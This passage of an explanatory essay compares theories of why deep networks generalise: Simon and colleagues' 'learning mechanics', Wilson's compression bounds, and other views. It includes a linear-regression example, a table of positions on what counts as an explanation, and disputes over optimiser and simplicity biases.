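Simon and colleagues start from that gap. They think a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with physics. It would describe how weights move during training, focus mostly on coarse averages, and favour "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds".

Linear regression shows the difference between predicting the error for one source of data and guaranteeing a limit on it for every source. Suppose the answer depends on 1,000 equally strong random inputs, with no noise, and the learner takes the shortest weight vector that fits 400 examples exactly. On average it recovers 40% of the true weights' squared length, so 60% of the variation in new answers remains unexplained. An experiment can contradict this prediction. A guarantee for every possible source must also cover sources where all the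 variation comes from rare inputs that the 400 examples missed, so it cannot ensure that the learner explains any of the variation.

They point to several successes. In networks that stay close to their linear approximation, theorists can predict test error accurately from the architecture and the structure of the data. A theory of how training settings should scale with network width lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. A smooth flow with a penalty on curvature closely reproduces the training path of several optimisers run on the full dataset.

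On the statistical and compression accounts, Simon and colleagues largely agree with Wilson's principles but consider them incomplete. They expect that learning amounts to some kind of compression, but want to know how the architecture, data and training rule produce it. They doubt that the answer will be a generic statement, because it must depend on particular properties of natural data. Some critics want a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues think both are necessary.

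The best predictions of test error come from linearised networks, which don't learn features and often need far more data than real ones. So far, exact solutions exist only for special cases of models that are non-linear in both the weights and the inputs. A theory that predicts averages also can't guarantee the test error of a particular network.

### What counts as an explanation

Much of the argument is about the word "explain", as the table shows.

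| Position | What an explanation must do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and colleagues | Predict correctly in every setting within a stated scope, relying on as few details of the network as possible | A measure that passes |
| Zhang and Louis | Also stay steady when the learned function does, and reflect how hard the data are | A measure that does this and includes feature learning |
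| Wilson | Give a formal, computable limit on error that holds for flexible models and separates real structure from noise | Why trained networks are compressible |
| Simon and colleagues | Derive from the training process, with numbers that experiments can check, what a network will learn | Solvable models of deep, non-linear networks |

Compression bounds already explain a good deal by Wilson's standard, but by Simon's they restate what needs explaining, because a network that compresses well has already found the structure in its data. More computation won't settle this difference over what counts as an explanation, but the two sides also disagree about facts.

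Wilson says that the optimiser's biases can help but are not necessary for respectable generalisation, and cites the guess-and-check experiments of Chiang and colleagues. Peleg and Hein, who repeated those experiments, and Pakman and colleagues, who used volume counts, both found that gradient training did clearly better. Generalisation without those biases may still be respectable, but the claim that the optimiser plays no major role is harder to defend at the sizes tested so far.

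If good solutions fill a larger share of weight space in larger networks, random sampling should work better as width increases. In the sampling experiments, it improved little or not at all, which suggests that the benefit of width comes at least partly from training, as Simon and colleagues would expect.

They also differ on how well established the preference for simplicity is. Wilson treats it as known that neural networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions, and that this bias grows with scale. Simon and colleagues list whether deep learning minimises any precise notion of complexity as an open question, because theorists have characterised such a bias only in highly specific settings.
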